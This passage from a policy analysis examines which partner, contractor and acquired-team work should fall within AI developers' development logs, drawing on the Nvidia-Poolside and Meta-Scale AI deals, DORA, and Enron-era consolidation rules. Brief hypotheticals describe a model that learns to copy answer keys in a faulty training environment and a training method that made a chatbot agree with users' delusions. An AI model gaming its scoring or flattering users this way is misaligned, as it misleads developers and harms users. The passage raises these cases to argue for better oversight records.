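Nvidia's deal with Poolside probably matters most for a log, because Nvidia licensed the software that Poolside used to build its models. The 109 people who received offers had worked on Poolside's Laguna model, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Kwon (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* that Nvidia would assign about 100 engineers to its Nemotron models. If Nvidia uses the software and the team to build a new Nemotron model, its log could record every run of that model and still omit the years in which Poolside learned how the software could go wrong.

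How much of a model's development history is missing from the developer's records depends on what the developer reuses from the start-up whose team it hires. Suppose the start-up trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and licenses the weights to the developer, which trains the model further with 3×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model under California's SB 53, although the start-up did most of the training. If the developer instead uses the hired team's methods to train a new model from scratch with 3×10^25 operations, the start-up's computing does not count, because the law counts the operations used to train a model's weights and not what the team learned from earlier work.

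That knowledge can still matter to safety. In a hypothetical case, the start-up's team discovers in January that a training method makes its chatbot more likeable but also more likely to agree with a user's delusions, and abandons the method. In June, after joining the developer, part of the team tries a variation of it. A log that began in June would make the idea look new, so an auditor reading it would not know to test for the earlier problem.

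### Look-back records

A look-back duty would require the developer to record relevant events from before it hired the team. Some rules already cover earlier periods. New York's ownership statements must cover the previous five years, and Enron had to correct accounts going back to 1997. The CMA measured Inflection's share of the chatbot market by visits to Pi in February 2024, the month before Microsoft announced the deal, because they best showed the strength of the business Microsoft was acquiring.

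The state and EU AI laws do not require a development log, so a developer has no duty under them to reconstruct one for a team it hires. If it tried, it would find some information much easier to recover than the rest.

| Information about the start-up's model | Best source after the hire | What the developer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | The weights, if the licence includes them | Nearly everything, by running new tests |
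| Computing used in training | Bills from the cloud company | A reasonable total, but not always the purpose of each run |
| Training data and settings | The start-up's files | Most of it, if the files survive and the contract gives access |
| Earlier test results | The start-up's files and saved versions of the model | Written results, or a repeat of the tests |
| Abandoned runs and reasons for decisions | Old messages and the team's memories | Fragments of uncertain accuracy |

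Inflection's computing records illustrate the second row. Inflection built its main computing cluster with CoreWeave, a cloud company, so an outsider might be able to check how much computing it had used. But no supplier would have a record of why Inflection chose one training method over another.

The best time to obtain the files is before signing, when the developer is about to pay and the start-up still has the staff to find them. Microsoft and Inflection negotiated a licence, a waiver, a loan and a support agreement together. A clause giving Microsoft copies of the training and test records for any technology it used would have been a small addition.

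When a developer reconstructs a log entry after the events, the entry should say so. It might read, "Written April 10, 2024. Training run of November 2023, from the start-up's files. Computing checked against bills; reasons for the run recalled by one engineer." The developer could then use a hash chain to prove when it wrote the entry, but not that the engineer remembered correctly.

A duty to look back also needs a limit, because every experienced researcher brings knowledge from earlier jobs, and a developer that hires one person from a rival cannot demand the rival's files. The CMA's distinction between recruitment and continuity helps set that limit. The developer should be able to identify the relevant earlier work if a team continues a project or reuses a start-up's code, data or weights, but there is no particular project to trace when one engineer arrives with general skills.

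### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI is a contractor that prepares training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, which valued the company at more than $29 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left with a small group of employees to work on "superintelligence" at Meta, but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent and do substantially more business with Meta.

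Meta stood to gain or lose almost half of any change in Scale's value, but its shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Meta would probably not count as controlling Scale under SB 53, and a fixed 50% ownership threshold would miss its 49% stake.

Under FASB's rules, Meta's lack of votes could make Scale a variable interest entity only if Scale worked almost entirely for Meta. Axios describes Scale as labelling data for all the major developers, including Google and OpenAI, so Scale did not meet that condition at the time of the deal.

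Warren and colleagues, citing press reports, write that after the deal Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties because they regarded Scale as effectively part of Meta. Within weeks Scale had cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. If enough customers leave, a company can end up working mainly for its largest investor, even if that investor buys no more shares. There is no sign that Scale has reached that point, but a test applied only on the day of the deal would not detect such a change.

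Ownership of Scale does not reliably show which developers need its records. If Google trained a model on data that Scale's workers labelled in 2024, Google needs the records of that work because the labelling affected its model. Meta's purchase of shares a year later did not change that need, but it meant that a rival owned almost half of the company holding the records.

### Contractor work that changes a model

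Some AI contractors label data, which means that people write example answers or choose the better of two replies. The developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they wrote or chose. Other contractors build training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. Contractors may also evaluate models, for example by checking whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

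A fault in a training environment can affect a model even if nobody at the developer makes a mistake. Suppose a contractor supplies 2,000 programming tasks, and in 50 of them the model can find the answer key and copy it for full marks. Even from this small share, the model may learn to look for answer keys elsewhere. If the contractor discovers the fault in March and sends a corrected version without mentioning it, the developer still needs to know which of its models trained on the old one.

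A sensible test for the log is whether different work by the contractor could have changed the model's behaviour or the developer's decision to release it.

| Contractor's work | How it could matter | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and example answers | They train the model | Instructions to workers, quality checks, version of the data |
| Training environments | Their scores decide which behaviour training strengthens | Version, scoring method, faults found later |
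| Evaluations | They influence the release decision | What the testers had access to, what they tried, all results |
| Payroll or building maintenance | It does not affect the model | Nothing |

Evaluations belong in the log even though they usually leave the model unchanged. If a developer hires two testers and records only the more favourable result, its log is misleading about why the developer thought the release was safe. Omitting labels that the developer bought but never used matters much less.

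### The supplier register in European banking

European banks already have to keep records about outside technology suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to keep financial firms working through cyberattacks and computer failures. Under DORA's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a firm that uses outside technology services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations, even if it can sue a supplier that lets it down.

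Each firm must also keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The European Union's *Article 3 General requirements for the templates of the register of information* (2024) requires information on direct suppliers and subcontractors, and provides for registers covering both single firms and whole groups. According to the law, as quoted by the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, firms must tell regulators at least once a year how many new agreements they have made, the kinds of supplier and contract involved, and what the services do.

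Even with detailed forms, firms have had to ask which contracts belong in the register. In the EBA's *Scope of Register of Information for Contractual Arrangements* (2025), a bank asks whether a parent in the EU must include contracts made by its subsidiaries outside the EU. In the EBA's *Identification of ICT Service Providers* (2025), an industry association asks the EBA to confirm that firms can leave out the technology subcontractors of suppliers that do not provide technology. An example might be the cloud company that stores files for a bank's caterer.

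An AI developer could keep a similar register, listing each contractor, the models its work went into and where the detailed records are kept. An auditor could compare the register with the developer's payments. If the developer paid 60 data and testing companies last year and the register lists 52, the auditor can ask about the other eight. The same check would reveal a large licence fee to a start-up whose staff had just moved to the developer. It would miss unpaid exchanges and payments made through another company in the group.

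DORA's register is only a partial model for AI. A bank mainly needs to know who it depends on and what would happen if a supplier failed. A developer also needs to know how the supplier did its work, because a labelling company can deliver on time and never suffer a cyberattack, yet use instructions that lead a model to learn something harmful. An auditor could use the register to identify which company to ask, but would still need a right to see its records.

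### Cost and confidentiality

Contractors may produce millions of labels, and logging every choice each worker makes would cost a great deal and help auditors little. A developer can avoid most of that cost by logging deliveries instead. If a contractor supplies two million ratings in 40 batches, the log needs 40 entries, each with the instructions, the results of quality checks and a fingerprint of the data. The contractor can keep the individual ratings for an agreed period in case somebody finds a problem.

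Record-keeping would still burden small contractors more than large ones, especially if every customer wanted a different format. DORA partly allows for this by requiring firms to manage supplier risk proportionately. A developer could likewise ask for full records of a dangerous-capability test but only a short description of a few hundred spelling corrections. The burden of look-back records is harder to limit, since a start-up may have run thousands of small experiments. Restricting the duty to work that the developer reuses would exclude most of them, although someone would have to define "reuses".

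Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A contractor's instructions can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, so Scale's customers had reason to worry that Meta owned part of the company. Hired employees may also have a duty to keep their former employer's secrets. Microsoft paid Inflection for a licence that dealt with this problem, but a developer that only recruits a rival's staff has no such permission.

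These concerns justify restricting who can read the records, but not failing to keep them. Each developer could see only the work done for its own models, while an auditor bound to secrecy read the contractor's files directly. In the Inflection case, the CMA similarly read internal documents from both companies, then published its reasoning without the prices, staff numbers and business plans. Readers can follow most of the argument, though they have to trust the CMA about the passages it removed.

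The CMA could also demand those documents by law, but it still had to extend its timetable by about a month after failures to comply with its formal requests. A private auditor without such powers would depend on the contracts for access. A developer that wanted auditors to be able to examine its contractors' work would have to secure that access before the work began, because a contractor that has lost the developer as a customer, or now partly belongs to a rival, has little reason to grant it later.

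## A rule of scope for AI development logs, built from the cases

Before a developer can ask a partner or contractor for records, it has to know which of their work belongs in its log. The accounting standards, export controls and AI laws in these cases use four tests for similar decisions.

| Test | Where it applies | What it brings in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Entity List before the Affiliates Rule; most duties in SB 53 | The named company and its branches | Subsidiaries, ventures and contractors |
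| Ownership of at least 50% | Affiliates Rule | Majority-owned subsidiaries | Chewco, Hyperion, Meta's 49% of Scale AI |
| Majority of expected losses | FIN 46 | Chewco, and possibly Hyperion | Conduits whose sponsors sold small expected-loss notes |
| Power plus significant exposure | FAS 167 | Those conduits, and probably Chewco | Hyperion, on Meta's reading; ventures with shared power |

A verifier can check legal form and ownership from company registers and shareholder lists, but a developer can easily change both. Lawyers prepared Chewco's papers in about 48 hours, and a company can sell 51% of a subsidiary to a friendly investor without changing who runs it. Under FIN 46, a sponsor had to give up some real risk to avoid consolidation, but the banks found that a very small amount was enough.

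FASB's current test comes closest to what a safety log needs, because it depends on who has power over important decisions. But FASB wrote it for debts, and as Hyperion shows, the decisions and risks that matter most to an entity's finances may have little to do with how anyone trains a model there.

### A candidate rule

The rule below adapts FASB's test. It is this reference's own construction, not a quotation from any law or proposal.

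> A developer must log work if it directs the training, testing or deployment of a model and stands to gain significant use of the model or its results.

A developer directs work if it can decide what to train, when to stop, which tests to run or who may use the model. As under FASB's standard, this power counts even if the developer never uses it, and even if it comes from a side agreement. Significant use includes running the model, selling it, training another model on its output, and relying on its test results when deciding whether to release it.

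The candidate rule differs from FASB's when companies share power. FASB's two drinks companies both left their venture off their balance sheets because neither could act alone. Under the candidate rule, a training run directed by two companies should appear in both companies' logs. If two companies each reported all of a venture's debt, anyone adding up their debts would count it twice, but two log entries for one training run do no harm if they carry the same run number.

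Under this rule, Meta would log its training at Hyperion, and Google would log the labels that Scale AI's workers prepared for Google's models, whoever owned Scale. A cloud company that only rented out chips would log nothing. The Indian test of GPT-4 is a harder case because Microsoft directed it, so it would belong in Microsoft's log but not OpenAI's. That is acceptable if Microsoft has to keep a log too, but a smaller partner might not have to keep one. A developer should therefore record every transfer of a model's weights and require the recipient, by contract, to report which versions it deploys and when.

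### One group's year

A hypothetical group of companies illustrates the difference between the rules. Each unit in the table is 10^25 operations, so the group's 100 units total 10^27 operations.

| Who did the work | Units | Parent-only log | Majority ownership | Candidate rule | Candidate rule with look-back duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
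| Venture, 20% owned, running the parent's jobs | 20 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor training the parent's model | 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up whose team the parent later hired | 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Share of the work logged | 100 | 60% | 70% | 94% | 100% |

Under FASB's test, the figure would be 90% if the parent had to consolidate the venture and 70% if the parent could argue, as Meta does, that it lacked power over the venture's most important activities. The contractor's 4 units would be missing either way, because hiring a contractor does not normally make it part of the customer's group.

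The candidate rule is also harder to avoid. If the parent moved 30 of its own units into the venture, a majority-ownership log would cover only 40% of the work. The candidate rule would cover 94%, because the parent would still choose the jobs and use the models.

These percentages measure computing, not importance for safety. The start-up's 6 units might include the abandoned training method that explains a later fault, and a decisive safety test might use too little computing to appear in the table. The look-back duty reaches 100% only if the parent reuses all the start-up's work. The table also assumes that somebody knows about all five sources of work, which a verifier could not take for granted.

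### Checking that the log is complete

A verifier cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A sensible start is a register of related entities. The developer would list its subsidiaries, ventures, cloud providers and contractors, and any start-up whose team it had hired. It would name who controls each entity and give reasons for treating any of that entity's work as out of scope.

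Powers and colleagues found that most Enron employees did not know who owned Chewco, including many who dealt with it. A register naming Michael Kopper would have shown the board and Andersen that an Enron employee ran the supposedly independent partner. It would not have supplied the equity Chewco lacked, and a developer could still leave an entity off such a register.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, shows why such a list would be useful. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending work on a dangerous model. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement, but it would cover only their business names, offices, major owners and contacts, not their subsidiaries or ventures. Officials could therefore issue an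 order binding a whole group of companies without having a list of them.

Each entity on the register would also regularly sign a statement that it had done no relevant work beyond what the log shows. A missing entry can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. A signed statement makes a named person responsible for the claim that nothing happened. Enron had no such person for the LJM partnerships, which Andrew Fastow ran and which did more than 20 deals with the company. Powers and colleagues concluded that nobody in management had accepted primary responsibility for overseeing them, and that the two officers assigned to review the deals had interpreted their jobs very narrowly.

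Signed statements offer little protection against someone willing to lie. Fastow told directors that Chewco had no affiliation with Enron, and he might have signed a statement saying so. In the least thorough of the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors take a company's representations largely at face value.

The developer and its partners would also have to disclose side agreements, meaning any contract, letter or message that changes who directs the work or who may use the results. This rule would have required Enron to disclose the letter of December 30, 1997, which let Chewco use JEDI's cash as collateral. The rule is harder to apply to unwritten promises. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the LJM partnerships, then bought five of them back after the reporting period closed. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when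 an asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three of these deals Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyer from loss, although they thought some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

A verifier can look for evidence of an unwritten promise in what the parties did later. If a developer sells most of a research subsidiary in December and buys it back in February, the verifier should ask who chose the subsidiary's training runs in January.

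The strongest check is direct confirmation. Financial auditors write to a client's bank and have the reply sent directly to them so the client cannot alter it. Barclays held $6.58 million as collateral for its supposed equity in Chewco, and a letter from Andersen asking about collateral could have revealed this in 1997. A verifier of AI logs would write to cloud providers and contractors to ask what work they had done for any company on the register.

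Suppose the invented parent leaves the contractor's 4 units out of its log. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 4 units take about 28 million chip-hours. A rough estimate of the group's total computing could miss a gap that small, but the gap would be obvious if the contractor confirmed a job of that size and the log had no entry for it. Comparing logged runs with total computing and energy use would be a further check, better suited to finding large omissions.

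Confirmation fails if the supplier colludes with the developer or if the verifier does not know whom to ask. To reduce the second risk, the verifier could write to every large cloud company, including those the developer had not listed. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and that commercial buyers face penalties if they fail to check a model's registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. A similar duty could require cloud companies to ask for a log number before starting a very large training run. A developer would then need a supplier's help or its own chips to hide such a run.

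The verifier also needs a right to answers, written into the developer's contracts in advance. Powers and his colleagues had no such right, and the LJM partnerships refused to give them documents.

None of these checks would have corrected a bad judgement about facts Andersen already had. In 1999 Andersen accepted that an entity connected with LJM1 met the 3% rule, and its chief executive later testified that the firm had been wrong. Andersen had also charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its audit fees, which gave it a reason not to object. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from holding a financial interest in the developer and forbid payments that depend on the audit's result. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly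 independent verification and records made as events happen.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

The candidate rule sets out what goes into a log, but a law would also have to specify who must keep one. Most of the laws in these cases start with a model's training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for starting with the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

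Their main complaint is that computing thresholds are a poor and unstable measure of risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at programming and mathematics. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models like it improve when they have more computing time to work on a question, and a threshold based on training does not count that time.

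Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law that applies to the whole company can cover such failures without requiring regulators to decide when an updated model has become a new one. An earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), notes that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly.

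A developer could evade a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing $1.8 billion of work among three sister companies that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has dealt with such tricks in other fields, and cite four doctrines.

Veil piercing allows a court to hold owners responsible for their company's obligations if they have ignored or abused the separation between themselves and the company. Courts use it sparingly. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) involved a taxi business divided among ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court refused to hold the owner personally liable on the facts alleged, because people may lawfully form companies to limit their liability.

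Substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies and treats them as one debtor, is also rare. An appeals court rejected it in *In re Owens Corning* (2005) and reserved it for companies that had disregarded their separate identities so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or whose affairs were so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor.

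Labour law's integrated-enterprise test is used to decide whether several companies count as a single employer, based on whether their operations are interrelated, whether they share managers, whether one office controls labour relations, and whether they have the same owners. In the 1965 case cited, the Supreme Court used it to count a radio station together with others in its group when deciding whether the business was large enough for federal labour law to apply. This calculation is very close to adding up the spending of the three sister companies.

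Common-control tests in banking law determine which companies count as a bank's parent. A company has control if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company has a "controlling influence" even if it meets neither condition. These tests combine a fixed threshold with a judgement about substance, as the Commerce Department did when it kept the power to list companies below its 50% threshold.

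Veil piercing and substantive consolidation are weak answers to the problem because courts apply them after something has gone wrong, mainly to decide who pays, while a developer needs to know in advance whether it must keep a log. The integrated-enterprise and common-control tests suit that purpose better, especially if legislators write them into the law instead of hoping that courts will adopt them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their argument is persuasive when a developer splits its entire budget three ways, but less so when it moves a single training run to a partner.

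All four doctrines also concern related companies, so they would cover the invented group's subsidiary and perhaps its venture, but not an independent contractor. It therefore works best to use a spending threshold for the whole group to decide who must keep a log, and the candidate rule to decide what goes in it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending threshold might cover too few companies if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group ARI, sets a much lower threshold of $100 million a year on training, but covers only developers that have also trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Its safety standards and examinations would apply to a covered model "regardless of who is using them or where they are being used". That wording would cover work at a partner's site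 as well as internal use.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. Their two most thorough kinds of audit cover all of a company's activities unless there is a reason to exclude them. An auditor would still need a rule for deciding what counts as part of the company. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on December 7 that the proposed Assure Act would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

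### Differences between a debt and a training run

Accountants can consolidate a group because every debt has a value in money. They add the debts together, cancel what the group's members owe each other, and check that the result balances. AI work has no such unit, and even computing is hard to count consistently. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the operations used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count work twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

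Risks cannot simply be added together either. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable model that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. The two might be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. A log can list both models, but it cannot give a total for their combined risk comparable to the $711 million of debt that Enron had to add for 1997. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss an omission just because it involved a small share of the group's computing.

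Model weights also differ from a loan in that they can be copied. Barclays lent Chewco $240 million once, and only Chewco owed it. A developer that gives a partner its model's weights still has them, and the partner can pass on more copies. Ball describes AI systems as "infinitely scalable and replicable". A balance sheet shows a company's position on one day, but a log that listed only the models a developer held on December 31 would miss a copy sent out in March. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders account for copying by also covering models made by modifying the named model's weights.

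Debts also have creditors, who keep their own records and complain if they aren't paid, but an unlogged training run has no equivalent. Once the cloud company has been paid, it has no reason to care whether the developer recorded the run. The people a dangerous model might harm may not know it exists. Enron could correct its 1997 accounts four years later, but correcting a log will not recover model weights that have already spread.

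Enron and AI developers also differ in intent. Powers and colleagues concluded that many of Enron's most significant deals with its employees' partnerships were apparently designed to improve its financial statements rather than to achieve a real business purpose or transfer risk. There is little evidence that AI developers use partners to avoid safety records, which is a good reason not to treat every partnership as suspicious or every missing entry as fraud.

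The candidate rule does not depend on intent, because an investigator needs to know about a harmful training run whether or not anyone meant to conceal it. Motives can also change once a rule makes avoidance worthwhile, as the banks' response to FIN 46 showed.

### Overbreadth, trade secrets and foreign law

The most serious practical objection to the candidate rule is that "directs" and "significant use" could cover too much. A developer that advises a university project and later reads its results might have to log the project. Companies afraid of penalties might record everything, and verifiers would struggle to find the entries that matter. A 50% ownership threshold avoids this uncertainty, but it leaves out 30% of the work in the invented group.

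Legislators could narrow the rule in several ways without returning to ownership as the test of what it covers. A high spending threshold would exempt small developers. Developers could log routine experiments in batches, as with contractors' labels, and keep full entries for large runs, dangerous-capability tests and deployments. If a developer listed a doubtful case in its register and explained in good faith why it had left the work out of the log, a regulator could require it to log such work in future without fining it for the earlier omission.

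Checking the log would also cost money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that their least thorough audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough ones several million dollars a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating at $1 billion, and a $5 million audit would cost 0.5% of that. Finding enough qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

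Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution, because a verifier with several developers' logs would attract spies. Hadfield would make registry disclosures confidential to the government, as tax records are. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict what they copy or take away. A log can reduce the danger further by holding fingerprints and locations of records instead of the records. A thief would then learn that a run had taken place and roughly how large it was, but not how to repeat it.

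Secrecy rules cannot settle a conflict between two countries' laws. An American developer may direct a venture in a country that bars companies from sending certain data abroad, or from giving records to foreign officials without permission. The developer could keep the detailed records in that country and let a local verifier examine them. If that is also illegal, the developer should name the venture in the log and describe what is missing, so that the auditor can qualify the audit opinion.

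Financial auditing offers a precedent for using market access as leverage. For more than a decade, China prevented the American audit regulator from properly inspecting the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in the United States. The regulator gained full access in 2022, after Congress passed a law that could have forced those companies off American stock exchanges. Hadfield's registry would apply similar pressure by requiring foreign developers to register their models before selling them in the country. But this pressure works only on companies that want to sell there. It would do little about a foreign laboratory that trained a model for its own government, or a venture whose work the developer used only abroad.
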